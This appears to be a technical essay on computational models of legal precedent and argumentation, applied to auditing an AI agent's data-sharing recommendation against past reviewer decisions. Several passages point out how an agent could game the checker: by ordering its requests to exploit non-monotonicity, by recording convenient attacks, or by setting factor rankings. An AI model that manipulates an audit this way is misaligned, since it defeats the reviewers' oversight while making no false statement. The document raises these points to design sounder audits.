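In the dimensional result model, a past decision binds a new case only if the new case is at least as favourable to the same outcome on every dimension. This is cautious, but almost any small difference in a number can stop a precedent from applying. A reason can relax the requirement by setting a threshold. If the reviewer had approved K1 because an agreement is enough for up to 50 outsiders, that decision would also force approval for 30.

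Prakken compares several versions of this idea using a dispute over whether a taxpayer who lived abroad for a time has changed their tax residence. Longer stays and larger shares of income earned abroad both favour a change. In the past case, the taxpayer spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there, and the court found a change. The table shows whether that case alone forces the same finding for two new taxpayers.

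| New taxpayer | Result model | Court's reason: 12 months and 60% are enough | Court's reason: 12 months are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, 75% | free | forced | forced |
| 24 months, 50% | free | free | forced |

The last column follows a model that Prakken himself proposes, in which a past decision binds whenever the new case meets the thresholds in the stated reason, regardless of its values on other dimensions. The taxpayer with 24 months and 50% has a weaker case on both dimensions than the taxpayer in the past decision, but that decision still forces the finding. Prakken acknowledges that a judge might reasonably treat the lower income share as grounds for an exception.

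To allow such exceptions, a model has to specify which values count against the outcome. Adam Rigoni does this with switching points, the values at which a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. His example in *AA-RM Wrestling* (2021) is negligent driving, where speeds above the limit favour the plaintiff and speeds at or below it favour the defendant. Most dimensions have no such legal limit. Prakken thinks that people who build these systems will often be unable to say whether, for example, earning 50% of income abroad is a reason for or against finding a change of residence, whereas everybody can agree that 60% favours a change more than 50% does. His model needs only such comparisons, but as a result it draws fewer distinctions.

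Horty's first dimensional reason model, published in 2019, turned out to be equivalent to his result model, so the court's reason made no difference. He revised it in 2020. The practical lesson for a reviewer is that "because of the confidentiality agreement" is an incomplete reason if the record also contains numbers. The reviewer should also say for how many outsiders the agreement is a sufficient reason.

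### Rules or analogies

The agent presented its argument as an analogy, but the reason model looks much more like applying a rule. Legal theorists disagree about which of the two better describes reasoning from precedent.

On the strictest view, a past decision creates a rule that governs every later case it covers, unless someone with the authority to do so overrules it. The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin have defended this position. Its best argument is that a rule does not constrain later judges if they may rewrite it whenever they dislike the result. In the data-sharing example, however, the strict view fails after two decisions, because K1 gives the rule "approve if there is a confidentiality agreement", K2 gives the rule "refuse if there are health records", and N falls under both.

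Many theorists therefore allow a later judge to narrow a rule. To keep the judge constrained, the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson set two conditions. The judge may only add restrictions to the rule, and the narrowed rule must still support the outcome of every case that relied on the original. A reviewer who wants to refuse N could narrow the rule from K1 to "approve if there is a confidentiality agreement, unless there are health records". This still supports approving K1, which had no health records. Adding "unless the recipient is an outsider" instead would break the second condition, because the recipient in K1 was an outsider.

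The reason model gave the same results, allowing refusal because of y but not because of x. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, a 2015 paper by Horty, established that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent, and his *The Logic of Precedent* explains the match here by proving that the reason model is equivalent to rule-narrowing under the Raz and Simpson conditions. Horty still prefers to describe precedent in terms of reasons. On his account, judges gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, and this explains why the two conditions make sense. A judge who meets them respects everything that earlier judges decided about which reasons matter more.

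Katharina Stevens, a philosopher of law, defends an account based on analogy, in which a judge matches features of the new case with features of the old one, and each case affects how the judge understands the other. The new case must at least have a counterpart for each feature that the earlier judge treated as most important. In one of her examples, a court has ruled that a mother is close enough to her child to claim for emotional distress, and a judge must now decide whether a kindergarten teacher is close enough to a pupil. The judge can't settle this from a list of factors in the first case and has to think about what the two relationships have in common. In doing so, the judge may find that the first case was about daily care more than kinship.

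That is the strongest argument for analogy, because analogy covers a step that the reason model leaves out. Rigoni, who helped to develop the reason model, agrees that this is an advantage, but he argues that the two accounts otherwise differ less than they seem to. Stevens allows a judge to distinguish a precedent only by a difference that opposes its outcome. Her relevant features must therefore favour one side, which makes them factors. The remaining difference is that the reason model starts with one fixed description of each case, while Stevens's account starts with several possible descriptions and uses the pair that match best.

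Rigoni also considers cases that no precedent settles. In his example, a pedestrian slips on an icy pavement outside a business. The new case shares three factors with a past case that the pedestrian won and four with one that the business won. Counting shared factors would favour the business, but it would give a traffic cone beside the ice as much weight as the size of the ice patch. An analogical model can weigh the similarities using constraints drawn from the psychology of analogy. The reason model can use rankings from earlier decisions. This ties the weights to what judges have held, but few case bases are large enough to rank every factor. Rigoni notes that both methods assume that resemblance should decide open cases, but a judge might do better to consider policy or morality.

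Rigoni concludes that the better account depends on what one wants from a theory. For auditing an AI agent, the fixed description seems clearly preferable, for the same reason that the agent should not choose its own factors. Stevens's approach is more useful to the reviewer, who can try other descriptions of N and K1 to check whether the factor list is missing something.

### Can sets of factors capture weighing?

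People who weigh considerations make trade-offs. In the tax dispute, a very high share of foreign income might make up for a short stay. Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, two British researchers in AI and law, objected that Rigoni's account can't handle such trade-offs. All the models above share this limitation to some degree, because they compare cases feature by feature without letting a gain on one dimension offset a loss on another.

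Prakken replies that a model of constraint is meant only to identify the cases that earlier decisions have settled, and that trade-offs belong to the cases that remain open. This seems right for N. The models don't weigh a confidentiality agreement against health records, but their output correctly shows that the reviewer hasn't done so either. An auditor needs to know that the weighing is still to be done, even if no program can do it.

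The reply works less well against a different worry, that a factor's force depends on the other facts of the case. Rigoni's driving example partly illustrates this. Slower driving generally helps the defendant, but driving dangerously slowly is also negligent. The same could be true of {a, b, e, x}, the request for which approval was forced. Suppose the organisation can revoke access to a person's data only because it keeps a file linking each record to a name. Revocable access, a pro factor, would then undermine the anonymisation, and the request might be weaker than K1. Approval would still be forced under the models, because they are built on the assumption that an additional pro factor never weakens the case for approval.

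Defenders of the models have partial answers. The reason model ranks sets of factors, so a and b together can outweigh something that neither outweighs alone. An organisation can also add the linking file to its list as a con factor, so that approval is no longer forced, but somebody has to notice the problem first. A decision is therefore forced only relative to a given list of factors and the sides they favour.

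Another answer is to divide the weighing into stages. A court may decide whether the parties had an agreement before weighing it against anything else, and earlier decisions can guide that step too. In the data-sharing example, past rulings might show which terms make a confidentiality agreement binding, and so whether factor b is present. Bench-Capon has argued that such intermediate conclusions have no role in precedential constraint. Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, and have extended the reason model to a hierarchy that runs from basic factors up to the main issues in a case. The extension is attractive for an audit because an agent that claims b is present would have to respect earlier decisions about b as well as those about what b outweighs.

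### Norms for machines from decided cases

The same models could also give an AI system its norms. Programmers can write norms in advance, but they will not foresee every situation. They can also train a system on examples, but then it is hard to tell what norms it has learned. Ilaria Canavotto, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, and Horty proposed an approach between these two in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). People decide particular cases as they arise, and the reason model turns the decisions into a body of norms. Different people can contribute, and nobody has to write a complete set of rules. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk in which Canavotto described her work on this with Horty and Eric Pacuit, with a robot childminder as a possible application.

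A household example in Horty's book shows how such a robot might work. Two parents, Jo and Jack, agree to treat each other's decisions as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and her homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks to do the same. He has done his chores but has not finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because his homework isn't done.

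Jo has ranked being at least nine above an unfinished dinner. Jack has ranked unfinished homework above being at least nine and having done the chores. The two rankings are consistent, and a robot with both on record can settle requests that neither parent has considered. If Max does his homework the following evening but again leaves his dinner, the robot must let him stay up. If Emma does her chores but leaves both her dinner and her homework, it must refuse. In each case the robot can name the decision it relied on, so a parent who dislikes the result can see which ranking produced it.

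Canavotto's summary describes a design but reports no trial of it. A related project, AXAIS, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, is aimed at larger bodies of norms. According to WWTF, the Vienna Science and Technology Fund, the project is meant to translate collections such as traffic codes automatically into a form that AI systems can apply and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers reason from cases.

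The robot would still get requests that past decisions don't settle. Suppose Emma has not done her homework, but there is no school tomorrow. The school holiday is a new factor in her favour, and neither parent has ruled on it, so Jack's decision no longer requires the robot to refuse. The robot would have to ask one of the parents, and the answer would bind both of them from then on.

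## Abstract argumentation over a set of decided cases

Horty's models leave N undecided. A robot childminder can ask a parent when past cases don't settle a question, but some programs have to answer every request. One way to do this is to treat the past cases as arguments, record which of them conflict, and compute which to accept.

### Which arguments survive attack

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the theory behind this approach in 1995. His argumentation frameworks consist of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. Researchers call the theory abstract because it leaves out the content of the arguments.

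Suppose an audit of N has collected four arguments:

1. Approve N, because the reviewer approved K1.
2. N includes health records and K1 did not.
3. The health records in N are anonymised, so they make no difference.
4. The reviewer refused K2 because of health records, although those were anonymised too.

Each argument after the first attacks the one before it. Nothing attacks argument 4, so even a cautious person should accept it. Argument 4 defeats argument 3, the only objection to argument 2, so argument 2 is acceptable too. Argument 1 fails because argument 2 attacks it and no acceptable argument attacks argument 2.

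The grounded extension is the set of arguments that this reasoning accepts. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. Its construction starts with G₀, the set of arguments that nothing attacks. G₁ contains everything that G₀ defends, G₂ contains everything that G₁ defends, and so on until nothing new appears. Here G₀ = {4} and G₁ = {2, 4}. G₂ adds nothing new, so the grounded extension is {2, 4}.

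Suppose the agent adds argument 5, that N has a confidentiality agreement and K2 had none, and records it as an attack on argument 4. Then G₀ = {5}, G₁ = {3, 5} and G₂ = {1, 3, 5}, so the argument for approval survives. The result would be the same even if argument 5 were a poor reply or false, so whoever decides which attacks to record has a lot of power over it.

A checker must also decide what to do when arguments attack each other. In HYPO's terms, K1 and K2 are counterexamples to each other and neither trumps the other, so "approve N, like K1" and "refuse N, like K2" are in mutual attack. The grounded extension contains neither. More permissive definitions include the stable extension, a set whose members do not attack one another and which attacks every argument outside it. Each of the two arguments forms a stable extension on its own, so an agent and its opponent could both truthfully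 report that their recommendations belong to one. A checker should therefore use the grounded extension to find out whether a recommendation has withstood the objections. The choice matters only when attacks run in a circle, because in a finite framework without circles the grounded extension is also the only stable one (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2020, *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*).

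### From past cases to arguments

AA-CBR, short for abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, builds a framework from a case base automatically, so nobody has to write down the attacks. Čyras, Satoh and Toni (2016), in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a default outcome, which applies to a case with no factors at all.
2. Create one argument for each past case, one for the new case, and one for the default. The default argument has an empty set of factors and the default outcome.
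3. Let a past case attack another past case, or the default, if the two have different outcomes, the attacker has all the other's factors and at least one more, and no case with the attacker's outcome lies strictly between them.
4. Let the new case attack every past case that has a factor the new case lacks. Such a past case is irrelevant.
5. Compute the grounded extension. If it contains the default argument, return the default outcome, and otherwise return the opposite.

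A case with factors X and outcome o attacks a case with factors Y and a different outcome when Y ⊊ X and no case with outcome o has factors Z such that Y ⊊ Z ⊊ X. The new case, with factors N, attacks a past case with factors Y when Y ⊈ N.

Čyras and his co-authors illustrate this with Bob, who wants to know whether £800 to £900 a month is a reasonable rent for his spare room. The default answer is yes. His room is small, has its own bathroom, and is in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym. There are three past cases on record. A small room rented for a price outside Bob's range, a small room with its own bathroom rented within it, and a small room in an open-plan flat also rented within it. The first case attacks the default. The other two each attack the first, and nothing attacks them, so the default answer of yes stands.

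If the record also includes a small room with its own bathroom, in an open-plan flat, that rented outside the range, that case attacks both of the default's defenders, and the answer changes to no. It does not attack the default directly, because the plain small room has the same outcome and lies between the two in specificity. This is the minimality condition in step 3. Without it, every relevant case with the opposite outcome would attack the default directly, and the default would survive only if a more specific case countered each of them.

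### The answer for N depends on the default

N has every factor of K1 and every factor of K2, so both cases are relevant and N attacks neither. K1 and K2 do not attack each other because neither has all of the other's factors.

If refusal is the default, K1 attacks it because K1 is an approval with more factors than the empty set. Nothing attacks K1, so the default is defeated and AA-CBR returns approval. If approval is the default, K2 attacks it in the same way and AA-CBR returns refusal. So if an organisation chose refusal as its default as a precaution, AA-CBR would approve N.

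The default does not always affect the outcome. A past case is nearest to a new one if it is relevant and no other relevant case has all its factors plus more. Čyras and colleagues proved that if there is only one nearest case, AA-CBR returns its outcome whatever the default. Paulino-Passos and Toni extended this to several nearest cases with the same outcome, provided no two cases on record have the same factors and opposite outcomes. K1 and K2 are both nearest to N but have opposite outcomes, so neither result covers N.

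A lawyer would say that neither case governs N, because each differs from it in a way that matters. AA-CBR applies both because it ignores which side a factor favours. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method with language models, points this out. AA-CBR treats y only as a factor that K1 lacked. An extra factor in the new case stops a past case from applying only if another past case has already made an exception for it. So K1's approval carries over to N despite the health records, and K2's refusal carries over despite the agreement.

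Ignoring the sides also causes errors in the other direction. A request with the factors {a, b} is K1 without the outside recipient, x. The case for approval is stronger than in K1, so the result model forces approval. But AA-CBR treats K1 as irrelevant because the request lacks x. With refusal as the default, it refuses the request, even though the reviewer approved K1 with an outside recipient.

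An answer that is the same under both defaults is not necessarily sound. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues give the example of a credit card applicant who has a limited credit history but a good relationship with the bank. The only nearest case is the rejection of an applicant with a limited credit history and nothing in their favour. AA-CBR therefore rejects the new application under either default, although a lawyer would use the good relationship to distinguish the earlier case.

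### Recording what each case lacked

We can build the sides into the case descriptions. We record each approval as its pro factors plus the absence of every con factor it lacked, and leave out the con factors it had, since the reviewer approved the request despite them. We record refusals the other way round. K1 had a and b and lacked y, so it becomes {a, b, not y}. K2 had x and y and lacked b and e, so it becomes {x, y, not b, not e}. We describe the new case, N, in full as {a, b, not e, x, y}.

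K1 now requires that there be no health records, and K2 requires that there be no agreement. N has both health records and an agreement, so it attacks K1 and K2. Nothing is left to attack the default, so the default stands. The answer still changes with the default, but now it should, because neither past decision covers N.

The table compares the two ways of describing cases on three requests. Each cell in the middle columns gives the answer when refusal is the default, then the answer when approval is the default.

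| Request | Factors only | With absences | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = {a, b, x, y} | approve, refuse | refuse, approve | free |
| {a, b} | refuse, approve | approve, approve | approval forced |
| {a, e, x, y} | refuse, refuse | refuse, approve | free |

The last two columns match in every row, and would for any request. A past approval is relevant under the new description exactly when the new case has all of the approval's pro factors and no con factors that the approval lacked. This is also the result model's condition for forcing approval. An auditor can therefore run the program twice, once with each default. If both runs give the same outcome, the record settles the request. If each run returns its own default, the record does not constrain the decision. If each run returns the opposite of its default, the record is inconsistent, because it contains both an approval and a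 refusal that bind the request.

This accuracy has drawbacks. Approvals now consist of present pro factors and absent con factors, while refusals consist of the reverse, so no past case can contain another with the opposite outcome. Past cases therefore never attack each other, and the layers of attack in Bob's example disappear. The program now applies the result model indirectly, although it still produces an explanation that a person can read. It also treats unchecked factors as absent, recording "not y" even if nobody has checked for health records.

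*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) used a different encoding for 32 trade-secret cases. It replaced each case with one copy for every subset of the losing side's factors. K1 would become two approvals, {a, b, x} and {a, b}. This corrects the error about the insider's request but not the one about N, because a new con factor still does not stop K1 from applying. The number of copies doubles with each factor on the losing side. The paper offers the encoding only as an illustration.

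### What a dispute tree shows a reviewer

AA-CBR explains its answers with dispute trees. A proponent starts by asserting the default, an opponent raises every attack on it, and the proponent answers each attack with a counterattack if one exists. When the default wins, every objection in the tree has a reply, and when it loses, at least one line of the dispute ends with an unanswered objection.

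For N, with plain factors and refusal as the default, the tree is very short:

- Proponent: refuse by default.
- Opponent: the reviewer approved K1, which had anonymised data, an agreement and an outside recipient.

A reviewer can see from this that the approval rests entirely on K1. But neither health records nor K2 appears in the tree. K2 is a refusal, so it does not attack a default of refusal, and it cannot attack K1 because it lacks b. Čyras and colleagues show that for each nearest case, either the case itself or a less specific one with the same outcome appears in some explanation. For K2, the less specific case is the default argument, which gives no sign that K2 exists. The explanation therefore reflects the computation accurately but leaves out whatever the agent left out.

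With absences on record, the tree has one more step:

- Proponent: refuse by default.
- Opponent: the reviewer approved K1, which had anonymised data and an agreement and no health records.
- Proponent: N has health records.

The agent's justification left out this distinction. With approval as the default, the corresponding tree contains K2 and the reply that N has an agreement. Together, the two trees show the reviewer that the remaining question is whether the agreement outweighs the health records.

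Such trees can become unwieldy when there are many past cases. A past case that shares no factor with the new one can still attack the default, and the new case then has to dismiss it. Čyras and his co-authors therefore define lean explanations, which leave out such cases.

### When the order of decisions changes the outcome

Suppose a record of decided cases implies the outcomes of two undecided cases. If somebody decides one of them as the record implies, the implied outcome of the other should stay the same. Logicians call this property cautious monotonicity, and Paulino-Passos and Toni proved that AA-CBR lacks it.

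An example from the AA-CBR literature is a simplified criminal court where the default is "not guilty". The court has convicted one defendant of homicide and acquitted another who killed in self-defence. It has also convicted one defendant of defamation and acquitted another whose damaging allegation was true. Two new defendants, Ann and Ben, each killed in self-defence and damaged somebody's reputation. Ann's allegation was true, but nothing shows that Ben's was. AA-CBR acquits Ann because an acquittal counters each conviction. It convicts Ben because no applicable acquittal counters the defamation conviction.

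If the court tries Ben first and convicts him, his case joins the record as a conviction for homicide, self-defence and defamation together. It is more specific than the acquittal for self-defence, so it attacks that acquittal and reinstates the original homicide conviction. AA-CBR now yields a conviction for Ann as well. Yet Ben's conviction gave the court no new information, and the reason for it was unrelated to self-defence.

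Paulino-Passos and Toni found the same weakness with their trade-secret cases. They describe two disputes in which a plaintiff's lawyer would win the first and lose the second if the court judged both on the existing record. The lawyer could win both by having the court decide the first and add its result to the record before deciding the second. An agent that controls when it submits its requests could exploit a checker in the same way without making any false statements.

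Their repair is a cumulative version of AA-CBR. It goes through the record from the least specific case to the most specific and keeps a case only if its outcome is surprising, meaning the cases kept so far would have predicted the opposite. Ben's conviction is not surprising, so it stays out of the framework and Ann's acquittal stands. Recording absences also prevents the problem for any fixed default, because past cases no longer attack one another.

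### Records with contradictions

The cumulative version also handles noise, which here means past cases with identical factors but opposite outcomes. In plain AA-CBR, two such cases attack each other, so neither enters the grounded extension, but they can still keep the default case out of it. The program then returns an outcome that no accepted case supports. The cumulative version keeps only the surprising case from each pair, so its record contains no such contradictions.

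That rule is questionable for an audit. Suppose two reviewers gave opposite answers to identical requests and no simpler case bears on them. With refusal as the default, the approval is the surprising one, so the program keeps it and drops the refusal, although an auditor would want to see both.

The rule did not reliably improve prediction either. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) tested both versions on 2,000 simulated decisions about a welfare benefit for people visiting a spouse in hospital. The researchers took the factors from a decision tree, a standard machine-learning model that splits cases by yes-or-no questions, and some cases with different outcomes had identical factors. When they left these contradictions in, plain AA-CBR was right 99.3% of the time and the cumulative version 82.9%, with large variation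 between runs. When they first reduced each group of cases with identical factors to its most common outcome, the two versions reached 99.5% and 99.6%.

A majority vote makes sense when the contradictions are errors in the data. In a record of approvals, a disagreement between reviewers may mean that the list is missing a factor, and a vote would hide the omission.

The same report used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 American defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The plain and cumulative versions of AA-CBR were both right about 66% of the time, against about 67% for decision trees. Their models were much smaller, averaging 13 nodes for the plain version and 8 for the cumulative one, compared with 143 for the decision trees. For individual predictions, the dispute trees averaged 12 nodes in the plain version and 6 in the cumulative one, about the same as a path through a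 decision tree. Six nodes are few enough for a reviewer to read, but the researchers measured only the size of the explanations and did not test them on people.

### Preferences, supporting cases and learned factors

*Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) changes how cases attack each other by letting a user sort factors into groups and rank the groups. The program compares two cases on the most important group and turns to the next group only if they are equal on the first. In one example, plain AA-CBR predicts good health for a patient who exercises, eats well and has an infection, because no past case combines these factors. Once a clinician ranks infection above exercise and diet, the prediction becomes poor health.

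Preferences can also settle N. If the organisation places only health records in the top group, K2 defeats K1, and the program refuses N under either default. If it places only the confidentiality agreement there, the program approves N under either default. If both factors share the top group, the answer again depends on the default. The ranking thus supplies a judgment that the reviewer has never made, and an agent that could set the ranking could decide N itself.

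The method was tested on predicting whether patients' brain tumours were progressing, with activity data from wrist sensors ranked above the patients' questionnaires. Accuracy rose to 0.78, from 0.72 for plain AA-CBR. A cruder way of adding the same preferences reduced it to 0.60, so small differences in the attack rules can evidently matter as much as the preferences.

Another change allows cases to support each other. Because of the minimality condition, plain AA-CBR can leave a relevant past case with no route to the default, so it has no influence on any outcome. In *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025) connect such cases by letting each one support less specific cases with the same outcome. The program treats a case that supports an attacker as attacking the same target. In their example about diets, a case that plain AA-CBR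 ignored now counts, which changes the verdict from healthy to unhealthy. They proved that every past case then has a route to the default, but they did not test the method's accuracy.

For N, with refusal as the default, K2 would now appear in the framework as support for refusal. The program would still return approval because K2's support does not counter K1, but a reviewer who looked at the whole framework would find the refusal that the dispute tree left out.

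Other versions learn the factors from raw data. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) combines AA-CBR with a neural network that identifies the objects in an image. The training images showed coloured shapes and contained a misleading pattern. In one class, for example, all the large cubes were grey, although colour was irrelevant to the class. With three classes, the system was right 76% of the time on test images that shared the pattern and 75% on images without it. NS-CL, a rival that also combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, fell from 99% to 82% but was still more accurate. An ordinary image classifier scored 49% on the images without the pattern. With six classes, the AA-CBR system trailed NS-CL by much more, at 63% against 91%.

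Resistance to misleading patterns would be valuable in an audit, but the system gets its results partly by replacing real precedents with artificial ones. The time to build a framework can grow with the cube of the number of cases, and people find large frameworks hard to read, so the researchers grouped similar images and used the centre of each group as a past case. In a record of approvals, such a centre would be an average of several requests, so a reviewer who traced the dispute tree to its source would find a precedent that nobody had decided.

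## Structured argumentation: opening each step to attack

In the audit of N, the agent could defend its recommendation by recording argument 5 as an attack on argument 4, whether or not argument 5 was relevant or true. Structured argumentation makes that harder. It builds each argument from premises and rules, and one argument attacks another only if its conclusion contradicts a specific part of the other. A reviewer can then see which part is under attack and what the attack would have to establish.

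### Premises, conclusions and the steps between them

Henry Prakken published ASPIC+, a general framework of this kind, in 2010 and later developed it with Sanjay Modgil. Its arguments start from a knowledge base of axioms, which cannot be attacked, and ordinary premises, which can. Rules lead from these statements to conclusions. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises hold, as in deductive logic. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless there is a good reason against it. The conclusion of one step can be a premise of the next, and an attack on any step is an attack on the whole argument.

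Suppose the agent argues that the reviewer should approve N because N shares a, b and x with K1, which the reviewer approved. An opponent can attack this argument in three ways.

- An undermining attack denies a premise. For example, the confidentiality agreement has expired, so N does not have b.
- A rebutting attack supports the opposite conclusion. For example, N is like K2, which the reviewer refused, so the reviewer should refuse N.
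- An undercutting attack, or undercutter, denies that the premises support the conclusion in this case. For example, N includes health records and K1 did not.

The undercutter only removes the support that K1 seemed to provide. It doesn't contradict anything the agent said about K1, and it isn't itself a reason to refuse N.

An attack does not always succeed. Users of ASPIC+ can rank arguments by strength, and an undermining or rebutting attack fails if it is weaker than its target. An undercutter succeeds regardless of the ranking, because it states an exception to the rule applied in the argument. The agent therefore has to answer the objection about the health records and can't dismiss it by insisting that K1 is a strong precedent. Given the successful attacks, a program can compute the grounded extension as before.

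### Walton's critical questions

The rules can come from argument schemes. A scheme is a standard pattern of defeasible inference, together with the critical questions that can defeat it. Walton (2010), in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*, gives the basic scheme for analogy:

- Similarity premise: two cases, C1 and C2, are broadly alike.
- Base premise: some statement A holds, or fails to hold, in C1.
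- Conclusion: the same goes for A in C2.

The scheme becomes the agent's justification when C1 is K1, C2 is N and A is "approval is the right outcome". In *Analogical Arguments*, Macagno, Walton and Tindale quote four critical questions for it, which have the following answers for N.

| Critical question | Answer for N |
|---|---|
| Is A true in C1? | Yes, the reviewer approved K1. |
| Are C1 and C2 similar in the respects cited? | Yes, if N really has a, b and x. |
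| Are there important differences between C1 and C2? | N includes health records. |
| Is there another case C3 that is also similar to C1, but in which A is false? | K2 shares a and x with K1, and the reviewer refused it. |

A reviewer could ask an agent these questions without using any software, and honest answers would mention both the health records and K2. But as Macagno and his co-authors point out, the questions don't determine which similarities and differences are important.

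Walton illustrates the difficulty with a dispute about a baseball. In 2001, Barry Bonds hit his record 73rd home run into the stands in San Francisco. The ball entered Alex Popov's glove, a crowd threw Popov to the ground, and another fan, Patrick Hayashi, picked the ball up. Law professors advising the court cited old cases about hunters who had pursued a fox or harpooned a whale. A baseball is very different from a fox, but in both disputes one person was trying to catch something and somebody else interfered. Walton therefore also considers versions of the scheme that name the respects in which the cases are alike, and suggests using factors and dimensions to identify them.

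### Schemes for arguing from decided cases

Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, wrote out CATO's moves as defeasible rules. They divide an argument from a precedent into two steps. For N and K1, the steps are:

1. K1 and N share the pro factors a and b and the con factor x, and the reviewer approved K1. So a and b together outweigh x.
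2. N has a, b and x, and a and b together outweigh x. So approve N.

Dividing the argument into steps shows which step each kind of distinction attacks. A pro factor that only K1 had would undercut the first step, because K1 might have come out differently without it, but there is no such factor. A con factor that only N has undercuts the second step, because a and b may outweigh x but not x and y together. The attack based on the health records is of this second kind.

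Another precedent can rebut the first step only if it also had a, b and x and ended in refusal. K2 lacked b, so it can't serve as a counterexample.

Each distinction is open to attack in turn by substitution or cancellation, CATO's two ways of downplaying it.

Prakken and his co-authors tested the rules on a dispute about a cocktail. Tony Mason, a bartender, invented Lynchburg Lemonade and discussed it with a sales representative of the Jack Daniel's distillery, which later built a national promotion around the drink. To argue for Mason, they cited *Bryce*, in which a software company had disclosed its method during a sales presentation and won. The analogy faced three distinctions: someone could work out Mason's recipe from the drink, only *Bryce* involved a confidentiality agreement, and the products in *Bryce* were identical. The uniqueness of the cocktail cancelled the first distinction,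 and Mason's security measures substituted for the agreement. The third distinction had no answer, so the argument for Mason failed.

The jury in the real case found for Mason but awarded him only a dollar. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the products may have been identical in that case too, and that nobody mentioned it because it was too obvious. These rules don't weigh distinctions, so a single unanswered distinction defeats the analogy, however minor it is. A factor missing from a case's list can create such a distinction.

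### Five moves over N

Suppose the agent now has to defend its recommendation against an opponent, such as an auditor or another program. As before, the organisation links a, b, x and y to a single concern, harm to the people the data describe. The table gives the grounded extension after each move.

| Move | What it attacks | Accepted arguments | Does the argument for approval stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
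| 1. Agent: N is like K1, so approve it. | nothing | 1 | yes |
| 2. Opponent: N has health records and K1 did not. | the step from K1 to N | 2 | no |
| 3. Agent: anonymisation cancels the health records. | the distinction in move 2 | 1, 3 | yes |
| 4. Opponent: in K2, health records prevailed despite anonymisation. | the cancellation in move 3 | 2, 4 | no |
| 5. Agent: K2 had no confidentiality agreement and N has one. | the step from K2 to N in move 4 | 1, 3, 5 | yes |

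Moves 2 to 5 are all undercutters, so no ranking of the arguments can block them.

Each move reverses the verdict, so whichever side moved last is winning. An approval that survived every objection in an audit log may have survived only because the opponent stopped looking for more. In this example, the reviewer refused K2 even though it also had a safeguard, anonymisation. The opponent could therefore argue that anonymisation in K2 substitutes for the agreement in N. This sixth move would defeat move 5, and the argument for approval would fall again.

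Move 4 goes beyond the 2013 rules, under which even a very weak pro factor can cancel a strong con factor if they share a concern. An earlier version by Wyner and colleagues is closer to Move 4. It places each factor on a scale from −10 to 10 and allows an undercutter when the cancelling factor is weaker than the one it would cancel. Another rule disregards differences below a threshold, but Wyner and colleagues concede that most thresholds will have to be assumed. Move 4 relies on a past decision instead of a number, which suits an audit better because the reviewer can look the decision up.

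Move 5 defeats move 4 and so restores move 3, the claim that anonymisation cancels health records. That claim is now accepted even though K2 is evidence against it. Move 5 doesn't support the claim; it only adds that N has a second safeguard. The agent should therefore replace move 3 with the claim that the agreement, alone or together with anonymisation, cancels the health records. Move 4 would not affect this claim, because K2 had no agreement.

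The case for approval therefore rests on b. The reason model gave the same result, since it permitted approval on the basis of the agreement but not on the basis of anonymisation.

### What a complete search finds

A record contains finitely many cases and factors, so there are finitely many ways to fill in the schemes. A program can try them all, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the opponent's persistence. Prakken and colleagues mention a Prolog program that already finds the arguments for most of the moves.

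For N, a complete search under the 2013 rules also finds an argument that the opponent never made. In K2, x and y together outweighed a, and N has all three, so the reviewer should refuse N. The agent can distinguish K2 because N has an agreement, but the opponent can downplay that distinction with the sixth move. The agent can likewise downplay the health records by claiming that the agreement cancels them. Both precedents therefore survive the attempts to distinguish them, and the two arguments rebut each other. Because neither argument is ranked above the other, the grounded extension contains neither.

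N is open, as it was in the result model. The agent was ahead after five moves only because its opponent had used K2 to attack a reply but never to argue for refusal. But even a complete search is limited to the recorded factors and cases, so it would not reveal an earlier data leak by the laboratory if nobody had recorded it.

### Who must reply, and when to stop

Lawyers settle unresolved disputes with rules about the burden of proof. Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, distinguish three burdens by asking who would lose in different circumstances:

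- The burden of production falls on the side that loses a point if nobody provides evidence for it.
- The burden of persuasion falls on the side that loses in the end if the evidence is balanced.
- The tactical burden falls on the side that would probably lose if the present stage were the last.

The tactical burden determines who must produce the next reply. It moved to the agent after move 2, to the opponent after move 3, and so on. The burden of persuasion doesn't move this way, and it decides the outcome for N because the complete search ended in balance. The agent may share the data only if the opponent bears this burden. Choosing who bears it has the same effect as choosing the default in AA-CBR, and the organisation has to make that choice before the dispute.

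There is a good case for placing this burden on the agent, because it chose the precedent and its proposed action may be hard to undo. The drawback is that many requests will go back to the reviewer, since K1 and K2 leave most combinations of factors open. For trivial or reversible requests, an organisation might reasonably relieve the agent of this burden.

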